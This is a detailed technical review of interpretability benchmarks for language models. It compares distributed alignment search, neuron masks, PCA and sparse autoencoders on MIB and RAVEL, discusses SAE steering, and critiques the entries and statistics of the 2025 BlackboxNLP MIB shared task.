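1. Choose *k* random directions in the activation space, all at right angles to each other.
2. Run the model on a base and a counterfactual input. In the base run, replace the part of the activation that lies along these directions with the same part from the counterfactual run.
3. Compare the model's output with the algorithm's, such as 32 in the addition example.
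4. Adjust the directions by gradient descent to make the algorithm's answer more probable, and repeat with other pairs.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed space, with leftover dimensions for activity that is irrelevant to the algorithm. The researcher has to choose the number of dimensions for the variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) notes that this takes a manual search and introduces Boundless DAS, which learns the number during training. Mueller and colleagues used the original method, with 16 dimensions for the carry.

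Geiger and colleagues also returned to the negation data from the 2020 BlackboxNLP paper, where swapping whole vectors in BERT had matched the algorithm on only small subsets. In a language model trained to solve the task perfectly, DAS found a subspace with 100% accuracy for the variable that records whether one word entails the other. But this subspace could be split into one part for each word, so the model apparently stored which words they were and not the relation between them. A perfect score therefore doesn't show whether the model has computed the variable or only holds what it needs to compute it.

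### Submissions and methods

A submission must include a *featurizer*, a function that turns an activation vector into features, and the inverse function that turns features back into activations. In the small network above, the rotation is the featurizer. Researchers upload both functions as Python scripts, along with their trained weights and a rule for choosing which word or symbol to intervene on. The rule is needed because, for example, the right answer to a multiple-choice question is not always in the same place. The organisers then run the swaps and compare the model's answers with the algorithm's.

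Mueller and colleagues tested five methods, which use the algorithm's predictions at different stages:

| Method | Where the features come from | How it selects features for the variable |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector | the activation vector as it is | takes all of them |
| Mask over neurons | the activation vector as it is | supervised training |
| Mask over principal components | unsupervised analysis of the activations | supervised training |
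| Mask over SAE features | unsupervised training | supervised training |
| DAS | supervised training | no separate step |

A mask gives each feature *i* a trainable number *m*ᵢ and mixes the base value with the counterfactual one:

new value = (1 − *s*) × base value + *s* × counterfactual value, where *s* = 1/(1 + e^(−*m*ᵢ/*T*))

During training, the temperature *T* falls from 1 towards 0.01. If *m*ᵢ is 0.5, *s* starts at 0.62 and ends very close to 1. By the end, the mask swaps each feature almost completely or leaves it almost untouched. Training favours features that produce the algorithm's answer when swapped.

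*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. It doesn't use any information about the algorithm, so a direction with high variation may be unrelated to the carry. Mueller and colleagues took the SAE features from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

An SAE reproduces an activation only approximately, so its featurizer has no exact inverse. Mueller and colleagues correct for this by adding back what the SAE missed on the base input:

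new activation = decoded new features + (base activation − decoded base features)

Without this term, the SAE's errors would disturb the model even if no feature changed. But the term also keeps the part that the SAE missed at its base value, so no choice of features can change any information about the variable in that part.

### Results on multiple-choice questions and addition

For each layer, Mueller and colleagues tried a few places in the text and kept the best. They report the average over all layers and the best single layer, here in brackets. These are the percentages for Llama-3.1:

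| Task and variable | DAS | Neurons | PCA | SAE | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions, position of the answer | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Colour questions, letter of the answer | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Easy science, position | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Easy science, letter | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
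| Addition, carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Cities, continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Cities, country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Cities, language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

With Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 included, there are 18 combinations of model and variable. DAS has the highest average across layers on all of them, but this is a rough measure because a model may represent a variable in only some of its layers. When each method is judged by its best layer, DAS is first or tied for first on 14 of the 18. The other four all concern the letter of the answer.

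The hypothesis for multiple-choice questions is that the model first works out the position of the right answer in the list and then looks up its letter. One base question states that salmon meat is pink and offers A gray, B black, C white and D pink, so the answer is D. The counterfactual moves pink to third place and changes the letters to E, Z, F and L, so its answer is F. The algorithm predicts two different results:

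- With only the position from the counterfactual, the model should choose the third letter of the base question, C.
- With only the letter from the counterfactual, it should answer F.

Replacing the full vector can score 100 for the letter without separating these variables. In the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the end of the prompt to predict the next token. If a researcher overwrites that vector completely, the model gives the counterfactual's answer, F, which is what the algorithm predicts for the letter. Any model that answers both questions correctly would pass this test, whatever algorithm it used.

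For the position, the same swap produces F where the algorithm predicts C. Swapping the full vector works better in the middle layers, where the model seems to have computed the position but not yet retrieved the letter. On the colour questions, swapping the full vector reaches 77% for Gemma-2 in the best layer but averages 44%, while DAS averages 77%. A method that separates the variables can change either one in layers where the vector holds both.

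In Gemma-2, information about the position moves from the right answer's letter to the end of the prompt in the middle layers, and the letter variable appears there only in later layers. This order is some evidence that the model uses the position to find the letter.

The results for addition are much weaker. Half of the counterfactuals are random sums, whose carry matches the base's about half the time. The other half always have a different carry, so a method that changes nothing should score about 25%.

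Copying the counterfactual's whole answer may score about 50%. In one pair with different carries, the base is 17 + 75 and the counterfactual is 11 + 71. Without the carry, 17 + 75 gives 82, which is also the correct answer to 11 + 71. The same happens in the other example Mueller and colleagues print, where 27 + 64 without the carry and 21 + 60 both give 81. If most of these pairs work this way, the masks' best scores of 55% to 58% are hardly better than copying. DAS does a little better, with 65% for Llama-3.1 and 69% for Gemma-2.

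Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a form that none of these methods can find. All five methods work with neurons, directions or SAE features. A 2024 BlackboxNLP workshop paper co-written by Geiger found that recurrent networks can store sequences in a nonlinear form, which a rotation would not separate. Arad and colleagues report that a team in the 2025 shared task improved on MIB's baselines with nonlinear featurizers.

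The figures for Gemma-2 also changed between versions of the MIB paper. In the preprint, Mueller and colleagues reported that DAS averaged 31% and reached 35% at its best layer. They called this chance performance and thought it was probably because Gemma-2 splits numbers into digits. In the published version, DAS averages 56% on Gemma-2 and 54% on Llama-3.1, which does not split numbers this way, so that explanation no longer fits the results.

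### Two signals in the Mary-and-John circuit

For the Mary-and-John task, Mueller and colleagues returned to the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which make later heads attend less to "John". Wang and colleagues had found that these heads signal both which name is repeated and whether it came first or second, but had not tried to separate the two signals inside the heads' outputs.

Here the algorithm predicts a number instead of a word:

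lead of "Mary" over "John" = 0.069 + 2.018 × position + 0.687 × name

Each signal is 1 if it matches the sentence and −1 if the researcher has reversed it. With both intact, the predicted lead is about 2.77 logits. Reversing the name lowers it to 1.40, and reversing the position lowers it to −1.26, so the model should prefer "John".

Because the output is a number, the score is the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual lead, and lower is better:

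| Method | Position | Name |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Mask over neurons | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Mask over principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Best choice of whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

Mueller and colleagues see this as evidence that the signals can be separated. The evidence is stronger for the position than for the name. An average squared error of 2.08 means a typical error of about 1.4 logits, which is as large as the predicted effect of reversing the name. Some of this error would remain even after a perfect separation, because the formula predicts the same lead for every sentence. The methods differ little, particularly for the position, where DAS and the mask over neurons are almost equal.

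### RAVEL and the attributes of cities

The questions about cities come from an older benchmark, *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), designed to test whether a method can change one fact about something without changing others. Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger are two of its five authors.

The main example uses Paris and Tokyo. A researcher runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of", but replaces the features thought to encode the continent with their values from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should output "Asia". The researcher then makes the same swap while the model completes "People in Paris speak". If the features encode only the continent, the output should still be "French". If it changes to "Japanese", the swap has also transferred the language.

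RAVEL scores both requirements. *Cause* is the share of cases in which the chosen attribute changes as it should, and *isolation* is the share in which the other attributes stay the same:

disentanglement = ½ × (cause + isolation)

An ideal full-vector swap would change every attribute, so it would score 1 for cause, 0 for isolation and 0.5 overall. Doing nothing would reverse the first two scores and give the same overall score. A method therefore gains nothing here by copying everything, unlike with the letter variable in the multiple-choice questions.

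The full dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. It includes 3,552 cities with six attributes each. Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama 2, an older model with seven billion parameters, and measured how well the results carried over to new entities and new prompts:

| Method | New prompts | New entities | Labels used to train the features or mask |
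|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | 65.6% | 60.1% | outputs expected after a swap, including for attributes that should not change |
| DAS | 57.3% | 56.5% | outputs expected after a swap |
| Mask over neurons | 49.8% | 52.2% | outputs expected after a swap |
| Adversarial probe | 50.9% | 48.8% | attribute values |
| SAE | 46.8% | 48.6% | none |
| Full vector | 39.5% | 40.5% | none |
| PCA | 39.1% | 39.5% | none |

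RAVEL introduced multi-task DAS. Ordinary DAS trains only on the cause score, so it can learn directions that also carry other attributes. The multi-task version penalises this during training.

No method separated all the attributes. All five supervised methods had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude, so the model itself may not keep these attributes separate. Huang and colleagues treat such failures as possible evidence about how a model organises its knowledge.

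MIB uses only the cities, with their continent, country and language. The answer should change in half of its tests and stay the same in the other half, so a method that changes nothing is right at least half of the time. The SAE averages for the country are 49% for Gemma-2 and 50% for Llama-3.1, no better than changing nothing. Even DAS averages only 57% and 58%. Its results for the continent, 75% on both models, are much better evidence that a method can isolate an attribute.

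### Are sparse autoencoders getting a fair test?

The SAE results drew the most attention to this track because many mechanistic researchers had adopted SAEs as their main way of finding features. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than ordinary neurons. Their averages support this, with SAEs behind neurons on 15 of the 16 combinations that include them and tied on the other, the carry in Gemma-2. The gap is 6 to 14 points on multiple-choice questions but only 1 to 4 points on the cities.

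One objection is that SAEs serve a different purpose. Researchers train them without labels to discover features nobody has thought of, but every test in this track starts from a variable somebody has already proposed. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the model may use concepts that differ from human ones, and an SAE could find such a concept without improving its score. DAS, by contrast, trains on the same kind of swaps that the benchmark uses to score it.

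The objection is convincing for DAS. Huang and colleagues had already found that more supervision led to higher scores, which they called unsurprising. In the MIB preprint, Mueller and colleagues described DAS as a "skyline" for judging unsupervised methods, meaning a target rather than an equal competitor.

The comparison with neurons is harder to dismiss, because neurons weren't trained on the labels either and the same kind of supervised mask selects from both. The main argument for SAEs is that their features are supposed to separate the unrelated things a single neuron responds to. If an SAE had represented the position of the right answer in a few dedicated features, the mask should have been able to select them.

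The gap between SAEs and neurons may come partly from information that an SAE fails to reconstruct, because swapping its features cannot move that information. A shortage of training data may explain less of the gap. A mask has to choose among far more SAE features than neurons, which is difficult with only about 100 training examples for the colour questions, but SAEs do at least as badly on the science questions, which have over 2,000.

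MIB also doesn't measure whether people can understand the features. A person can guess what an SAE feature means from the passages that activate it most. DAS needed half of the model's dimensions to represent the answer's letter, and its directions have no readable description. A researcher exploring an unfamiliar model could reasonably prefer SAEs despite these results, as long as interventions then confirm that the model uses the features.

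### Comparing sparse autoencoders with each other

MIB tests whether SAEs are better than other methods. To find out which SAEs are best, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types for *SAEBench* and scored them on eight measures. Most of the team, including Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Samuel Marks, come from the mechanistic community.

In its basic form, an SAE learns by minimising two quantities at once:

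loss = (reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of feature activations)

The first term rewards an accurate copy of the activation, and the second rewards using few features. Researchers usually compare SAEs by how well they balance the two, but a good balance does not guarantee useful features. In theory, an SAE with unlimited features could give every activation its own feature. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active feature, but those features would explain nothing.

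A more common problem is *feature absorption*. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE can use one fewer feature for pigs by activating only its "pig" feature and reserving its "mammal" feature for other mammals. The "mammal" feature then seems to work in most passages but is unexpectedly inactive in some. SAEBench measures how often this happens. It also tests whether a language model can predict from a feature's description when the feature will be active, and whether removing features can erase a model's dangerous biological knowledge without harming its other abilities.

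One of the eight measures is RAVEL, in which a trained mask chooses which SAE features to transfer from one city to another, as in MIB. Both benchmarks therefore use supervision to test features that an SAE learned without supervision, but Karvonen and colleagues use the score mainly to rank SAEs.

Karvonen and colleagues found that better scores on the usual measures did not reliably lead to better results on other tests. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, were slightly worse at balancing accuracy and sparsity but much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with SAE size. MIB's results come from two existing collections of SAEs, so they may not apply to newer designs. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of their tasks, which makes it less likely that MIB's negative result is just a product of its scoring.

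### Choosing features by their effect

Soon after the MIB preprint, three of its authors published a partial defence of SAEs, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025). To steer a model, people usually choose which SAE feature to amplify by looking at the passages that activate it. Arad and colleagues argue that this often finds the wrong feature, because one that detects a concept in the input may have little effect on the output.

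For example, a feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2 responds strongly to the word "primary". Amplifying it a little has no visible effect, and amplifying it a lot makes the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. Amplifying a feature related to hair in layer 22 by the right amount leads the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

To tell such features apart, Arad and colleagues first list the 20 tokens that each feature promotes most directly, according to the model's own output weights. They then compute an *output score*:

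1. Give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".
2. Amplify the feature strongly and find the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions.
3. Multiply that token's probability by a factor that is close to 1 for top-ranked tokens and falls towards 0 for those at the bottom.
4. Subtract the same quantity for the model without the intervention.

The "primary" feature scores almost zero, and the "hair" feature scores 0.81. The test needs only one run of the model for each feature and no labelled examples of the concept, so it keeps the main advantage of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Features in the first half of the model mostly reflected the input, while features with a strong effect on the output appeared mainly in the last third.

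Arad and colleagues then tried this on AxBench, a benchmark for steering on which SAEs had done badly. The table shows some of the scores for a Gemma-2 model with nine billion parameters, where higher is better:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new run without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
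| ReFT-r1, a trained edit to the activations | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper claims a two- to threefold improvement, which is true against AxBench's published scores. Compared with the paper's own run without the filter, scores rise by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. Something else in the set-up must account for the rest of the claimed improvement, especially in layer 31. With the filter, SAEs come close to some supervised methods and outperform ReFT-r1 in layer 31, but prompting the model works about twice as well.

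This is a good reply to AxBench but does not explain the results in MIB. MIB already uses masks to select SAE features by their effect on the model's answer, so selecting features by the inputs that activate them can't be why SAEs did worse than neurons there. Steering is also an easier test. A feature can make a model write about hair without being the only place where the model represents hair, whereas MIB requires a swap to produce one particular answer.

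Later work looked for better ways to choose features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best strategy. SAEs sometimes split one concept into several features, and those whose directions are similar to that of a probe for the concept tend to steer about equally well. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from the SAE's weights alone how strongly a researcher would have to amplify each feature. Features whose directions have many close neighbours tended to need different amplification from isolated ones, with a rank correlation of up to −0.546. On Qwen3-8B, the weights helped predict whether a feature could steer the model at all, but not how much amplification was needed for those that could.

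## The 2025 shared task

MIB's leaderboards accept entries at any time. In 2025 the BlackboxNLP organisers used them to run a competition with a deadline. Four teams submitted ten methods in total, eight for finding circuits and two for finding causal variables. Arad and colleagues reported the results.

The teams developed their methods on MIB's public data and submitted them through its leaderboards, which score entries on the private test sets. Circuits were again scored by CPR (higher is better) and CMD (zero is best). Circuit entries had to cover only three combinations of model and task, all using the benchmark's two smallest models: the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5, and the colour questions in Qwen-2.5.

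### Combining existing methods

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) at LMU Munich suspected that different methods favour different parts of a model, and that combining methods would therefore be more reliable than using any one of them. They tried this in two ways.

The simpler way was to average the scores that three versions of attribution patching, the plain one and two with integrated gradients, give each edge. If an edge gets 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2, its new score is 0.2. The three scores are comparable because they all estimate the effect of patching that edge. Mondorf and colleagues also tried the maximum, which favours edges that any one method rates highly, and the minimum, which favours edges that all three rate highly, but the average worked best.

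The other way was to use a fast method to start a slow one. The slow method was edge pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024. Like the learned masks in MIB, it trains a number for each edge that determines how much of the edge to keep. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score all edges with integrated gradients, ignore the signs, and rank the edges within each layer.
2. Turn the ranks into starting probabilities of keeping each edge, with an average of 5% or 10%.
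3. Train the mask for 1,000 steps.
4. Give each edge a positive or negative sign again.

During training, a partly random number *s* between 0 and 1 determines how much of an edge is active:

mask value = min(1, max(0, 1.2*s* − 0.1))

The stretching lets the mask switch edges fully on or off. An *s* of 0.05 becomes −0.04 after stretching, which the formula raises to 0, and an *s* of 0.95 becomes 1.04, which it lowers to 1. Values in between remain adjustable, so gradient descent can still train the mask.

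Step 4 is necessary because the circuits for CPR should contain edges that help with the task, and a mask value shows only how much an edge matters, not whether it helps. For each task, Mondorf and colleagues either reused the signs from step 1 or took them from the gradient of an output measure with respect to the mask.

Mondorf and colleagues' final entry averages all four sets of scores, three from attribution patching and one from edge pruning. The sets have equal weights but may not influence the average equally, because a score derived from a trained mask may be on a different scale from an estimated change in logits. They call this part of the method heuristic.

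### Choosing edges more carefully

Finding a circuit involves scoring the edges and then choosing which to keep. The Technion paper *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) left the integrated-gradients scores unchanged and modified the selection step in three ways.

**Resampling** removes edges with unreliable signs. When Nikankin and colleagues scored edges on ten samples of the data, 9.1% of them changed sign at least once for GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, as did 6.5% for Qwen-2.5 on the colour questions. An edge that helps in one sample and harms in another may only have a noisy score. To filter such edges out, the team drew ten new training sets with replacement from the original data, a technique called bootstrapping. For each edge they then computed an interval from the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of its ten scores:

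*μ* ± 1.96 × *σ*/√10

They kept the edge if the whole interval lay on one side of a fixed threshold.

The team calls this a 95% confidence interval, but it is much too narrow. In ordinary bootstrapping, *σ* already estimates how much the score would vary from one dataset to another, so the interval would be *μ* ± 1.96*σ*. Dividing by √10 makes it about three times narrower, and more rounds of resampling would shrink it further without any new data. Suppose an edge's scores have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the threshold is zero. The edge passes under the team's interval, which runs from 0.008 to 0.032, but would fail under the ordinary one, which runs from −0.019 to 0.059.

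**A ratio of positive edges** is meant to improve CMD. For this metric, MIB chooses edges by the absolute value of their scores, so a circuit can include many edges that harm performance. Nikankin and colleagues first reserve a share of the places for the edges with the highest positive scores, then fill the rest by absolute value. For example, if four edges have scores of 5, −4, −3 and 2 and the circuit has room for three, ranking by absolute value selects 5, −4 and −3. With a ratio of 0.6, the first two places go to 5 and 2, and the last goes to −4.

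**Integer programming** replaces MIB's greedy search, which starts at the output and repeatedly adds the best edge that connects to the circuit so far. This can miss better combinations. Suppose that a circuit may have only two edges, and that the model's output receives an edge from component A with a score of 5 and one from component B with a score of 4. The best edge into A scores 1, and the best edge into B scores 4. The greedy search takes A first and ends with a total of 6, while the route through B has a total of 8. An integer program gives each edge *e* a variable *x*ₑ that is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not, and maximises

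Σ score(*e*) × *x*ₑ, subject to Σ *x*ₑ ≤ *k*

where *k* is the largest number of edges allowed. Further constraints keep the circuit connected.

On the validation data, resampling improved CPR for all six combinations of model and task the team tried, but its effect on CMD was inconsistent. On the Mary-and-John task, it lowered CMD from 0.056 to 0.035 for Gemma-2 but raised it from 0.025 to 0.285 for Qwen-2.5. The team therefore combined integer programming with resampling for CPR and with the ratio for CMD. The exact ratio made little difference, since nine settings between 0.3 and 0.9 produced at most three different CMD scores on any task.

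On the public test sets, these combinations beat the team's own run of the greedy search in eight of 12 comparisons, mostly by small margins. Average CPR rose from 2.54 to 2.56, while average CMD got slightly worse, from 0.075 to 0.077.

In early experiments, integer programming found circuits with much higher total scores than the greedy search did, but these circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores do not match the edges' true importance closely enough for better selection to make circuits much more faithful.

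### Scoring whole paths

*IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025), from the Politecnico di Milano, scored complete paths from the input embeddings to the output. Its method, *isolating path effects*, removes one path at a time and leaves the others intact.

In an invented example, a component receives 2 from the embedding of a word and 3 from elsewhere, and doubles what it receives. It normally outputs 10. To remove the path from the embedding through this component directly to the output, the researcher does the following:

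1. Subtract 2 from the component's input, which leaves 3.
2. Compute the new output, which is 6, a change of −4.
3. Add −4 to the model's final state and calculate the new prediction.

Any later components still receive the original output of 10. In ordinary edge patching, they would receive 6 and change their own outputs too, so the edge's score would include every route that starts with that edge. For a longer path, the researcher passes the change from step 2 to the next component on the path and repeats the calculation. A second version of the method replaces the word's contribution with the one from the counterfactual sentence instead of removing it.

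A model has far too many paths to test them all. Brunello and colleagues therefore work backwards from the output, extend each path by one component at a time, and drop any path whose effect is below a threshold. This assumes a complete path never has a larger effect than its final stretch. The assumption can fail when two inputs to a component cancel out, because the final stretch then has little effect even though each complete path has a large one.

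In the counterfactual version, the score for a path is the average of two relative changes:

½ × (rise in *P*(John) / original *P*(John) + fall in *P*(Mary) / new *P*(Mary))

If the probability of "John" rises from 0.02 to 0.03 and that of "Mary" falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the score is ½ × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.35.

With a low threshold, the method recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit for GPT-2 small, but only 47.6% of the edges. These percentages don't count components and edges that the method wrongly included. Lowering the threshold adds more of the true circuit, but also much more of the rest of the model.

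MIB accepts scores for edges but not for paths, so Brunello and colleagues gave each edge the sum of the scores of all paths that contain it. This discards the method's main contribution, the information about which edges belong together, so the benchmark can't measure it.

Switching from removal to counterfactual values improved the scores for GPT-2 small, raising CPR from 0.72 to 2.24 and lowering CMD from 0.28 to 0.02, but the match with Wang and colleagues' circuit improved only slightly. This strengthens the suspicion that methods score better on MIB when they disable parts of a model in the same way as the test does.

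### How much the circuit scores improved

These are the results for the three mandatory combinations on the private test sets, with CMD first and CPR second:

| Method | GPT-2 small, Mary and John | Qwen-2.5, Mary and John | Qwen-2.5, colour questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on the inputs (baseline) | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.73 | 0.05 / 1.15 |
| Mondorf and colleagues, average of three | 0.02 / 2.11 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.07 / 0.79 |
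| Mondorf and colleagues, fast method then slow | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 |
| Mondorf and colleagues, average of four | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |
| Brunello and colleagues, counterfactual | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | 0.54 / 0.45 |

The baseline scores come from Mondorf and colleagues. Arad and colleagues report different scores, also labelled as private results, but these match the public results in the MIB paper. The mix-up makes the entries look better than they are. Nikankin and colleagues beat the public baseline on the Mary-and-John task for both models, but they are level with or behind the private baseline on all three combinations.

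Averaging four methods gives a mean CPR of 1.83, clearly better than the baseline's 1.59, though most of the gain comes from GPT-2 small. The two are practically equal in CMD. This may be because Mondorf and colleagues tuned their edge pruning to minimise CMD − CPR on the validation data. CPR differs between methods by tenths and CMD usually by hundredths, so CPR probably dominated the choice.

Mondorf and colleagues also claim consistent improvements from averaging three methods, but the private results don't support this. The average has the same mean CPR as the baseline, and on the colour questions CPR falls from 1.15 to 0.79.

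The path method does well on GPT-2 small but fails on Qwen-2.5, where its Mary-and-John scores are only slightly better than those of random circuits (0.72 and 0.28 on the public set). Brunello and colleagues think it found too few edges because Qwen-2.5 has more layers and so many more possible paths. A lower threshold might help, but the computation required grows exponentially as the threshold falls.

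Only the Technion team submitted circuits for the larger models. On the Mary-and-John task for Llama-3.1, its CPR is 2.39, improving on the public baseline's 2.08. On the colour questions for the same model, its CMD is 0.45, far worse than the 0.14 for integrated gradients and the 0.09 for plain attribution patching. Its CPR on those questions is still higher than that of integrated gradients, 1.22 against 1.05, which is possible because CPR and CMD use different circuits.

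Neither Nikankin and colleagues nor the organisers explain the CMD of 0.45. Resampling could be the cause if the team used it for this entry, since it had raised CMD just as sharply for Qwen-2.5 on the validation data. This result and the path method's failures contradict the claim by Arad and colleagues that all submissions matched or beat the strongest baselines.

Many of the remaining differences are too small to interpret, especially on the 50 colour questions, and none of the three papers gives error bars for its benchmark scores. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that varying several search settings at once produced many different circuits for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. A small lead on the leaderboard may therefore depend on settings that have little to do with the method's central idea.

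The teams also had trouble reproducing the baselines. Mondorf and colleagues say they could not match the published scores exactly. Nikankin and colleagues report a CPR of 5.62 for their greedy baseline with Gemma-2 on the Mary-and-John task, compared with 3.20 for integrated gradients in the MIB paper. The fixed data and metrics evidently did not specify every detail of the calculation.

The organisers did not compare running times, although all three teams used more computation than the baseline. Mondorf and colleagues ran three attribution methods and 1,000 training steps, and also searched for the best training settings. Integer programming scales poorly with the number of edges. Someone with limited computing resources would need to know how much of the improvement a few more gradient passes could have achieved.

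### Non-linear features for causal variables

Lea Hirlimann and colleagues submitted the only two methods in the track for causal variables. Both extended DAS, the supervised method that had done best among MIB's baselines. DAS only rotates activations, so it can't isolate a variable that the model stores in a non-linear form. This might explain its poor results on the carried 1 in addition problems.

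As Arad and colleagues describe it, the more flexible method passes the features *x* through a small neural network during training, at the stage where DAS mixes the base and counterfactual values:

*h* = GeLU(*W*ᵤ*x*)

new features = tanh(*W*_d*h*)

*W*ᵤ and *W*_d are matrices of trained weights. GeLU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero, while tanh maps every value to between −1 and 1. Training can therefore use combinations of features that no single direction captures. The simpler method, which the organisers call orthogonal, omits the small network and applies only tanh.

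The table shows the percentage of swaps with the predicted result, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Model, task and variable | DAS | Tanh only | Small network and tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, cities, continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Llama-3.1, cities, country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Llama-3.1, cities, language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Llama-3.1, addition, carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | not submitted |
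| Llama-3.1, colour questions, position | 77 (91) | not submitted | 81 (94) |
| Llama-3.1, colour questions, letter | 94 (100) | not submitted | 95 (100) |
| Qwen-2.5, colour questions, position | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
| Qwen-2.5, colour questions, letter | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |

The largest gains in the competition are on RAVEL's questions about cities. A method that changes nothing already scores about 50%, so the rise from 58% to 70% on identifying a city's country more than doubles the margin over that baseline.

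Some of the improvement may come from better tuning, since Mueller and colleagues had not tuned their baselines thoroughly. It is also unclear how well the test data were hidden, because Arad and colleagues list a public and a private test set for every other task but only a single set of 1,000 examples for RAVEL.

The simpler method did no better than DAS on the carry. The more flexible method might have better tested whether Llama-3.1 stores the carry in a non-linear form, but the team did not submit it for addition, so that question remains open.

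### Can a featurizer find a variable that the model does not use?

Arad and colleagues cite *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), in which Denis Sutter and colleagues show that non-linear featurizers may be able to locate almost any variable, including ones that are not in the model. A flexible featurizer can therefore score well even when the model does not contain the variable. Tiago Pimentel, one of Sutter's co-authors, had recommended powerful probes in a 2020 paper.

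Suppose, for instance, that a model does addition with a memorised table of sums and never computes a carry. When it reads 17 + 25, its activations still contain both numbers. The problem can arise in three steps:

1. A flexible featurizer computes from 17 and 25 that the carry is 1 and makes this one of its features.
2. The researcher sets the feature to 0, and the inverse function turns the features back into an activation. Training has taught it to return the activation that the model would have for 11 + 21.
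3. The model looks up 11 + 21 and answers 32.

This is the answer the school method gives for 17 + 25 without the carry, so it counts as a success in the test. But only the featurizer computed a carry. A rotation is much less prone to this problem because it can't calculate a carry from the digits. Probing researchers use control tasks to detect a similar problem with powerful probes.

How far the objection applies to the two entries depends on whether the organisers tested the more flexible method with its small network, which Arad and colleagues say the method uses only in training. If they tested it without the network, the benchmark scored something much closer to an ordinary rotation, which has little ability to create a variable that the model doesn't already have.

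Two results make it less likely that the gains on RAVEL are spurious, though neither was planned as a control and neither is conclusive. If featurizers could construct any variable, the simpler method should have found the carry too, but it stayed at 53%. It also scored almost the same as the more flexible method on the cities, although extra flexibility should have helped if the featurizers were computing the answers themselves.

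Arad and colleagues ask for more controls without specifying any. Earlier work on probing and on RAVEL suggests several:

- **An untrained model.** Researchers could train the same featurizer on a copy of the model with random weights. A high score there would have to come from the featurizer, and subtracting it from the real score would give a measure like selectivity.
- **A wrong algorithm.** They could train it to find a variable from a procedure that the model is known not to follow. If it succeeds, the test can't distinguish a right hypothesis from a wrong one.
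- **New cases.** They could hold out whole cities or pairs of digits, as Huang and colleagues did with entities in RAVEL. A featurizer that had memorised its training pairs would fail on the new ones, although one that had learned to add would still pass.

### Who took part, and who has used the benchmark since

Only four teams took part. Hirlimann's paper and the one by Mondorf and colleagues each have nine authors and share eight of them, so the entries came from three groups, in Munich, Haifa and Milan.

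The Haifa group helped to run the competition. Arad and colleagues wrote the official report as organisers, and two of them, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, also co-wrote the Technion entry. Four of the entry's seven authors had helped to build MIB. A private test set protects a competition only if entrants can't see it, and the report does not mention the overlap or explain how the organisers dealt with it. The scores don't suggest an unfair advantage, since the Technion entry was level with the baseline or behind it on the mandatory combinations. Still, the competition would be more convincing as a standard if its organisers had not competed.

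The results tables are also mostly empty. In the circuit track, two of the three teams submitted only the three mandatory combinations out of 11, and the Technion team submitted nine. Nobody submitted circuits for Llama-3.1 on the science questions. In the other track, nobody submitted anything for Gemma-2, the science questions or the Mary-and-John task. Arad and colleagues suggest that teams did not have enough memory, time or access to processors before the deadline.

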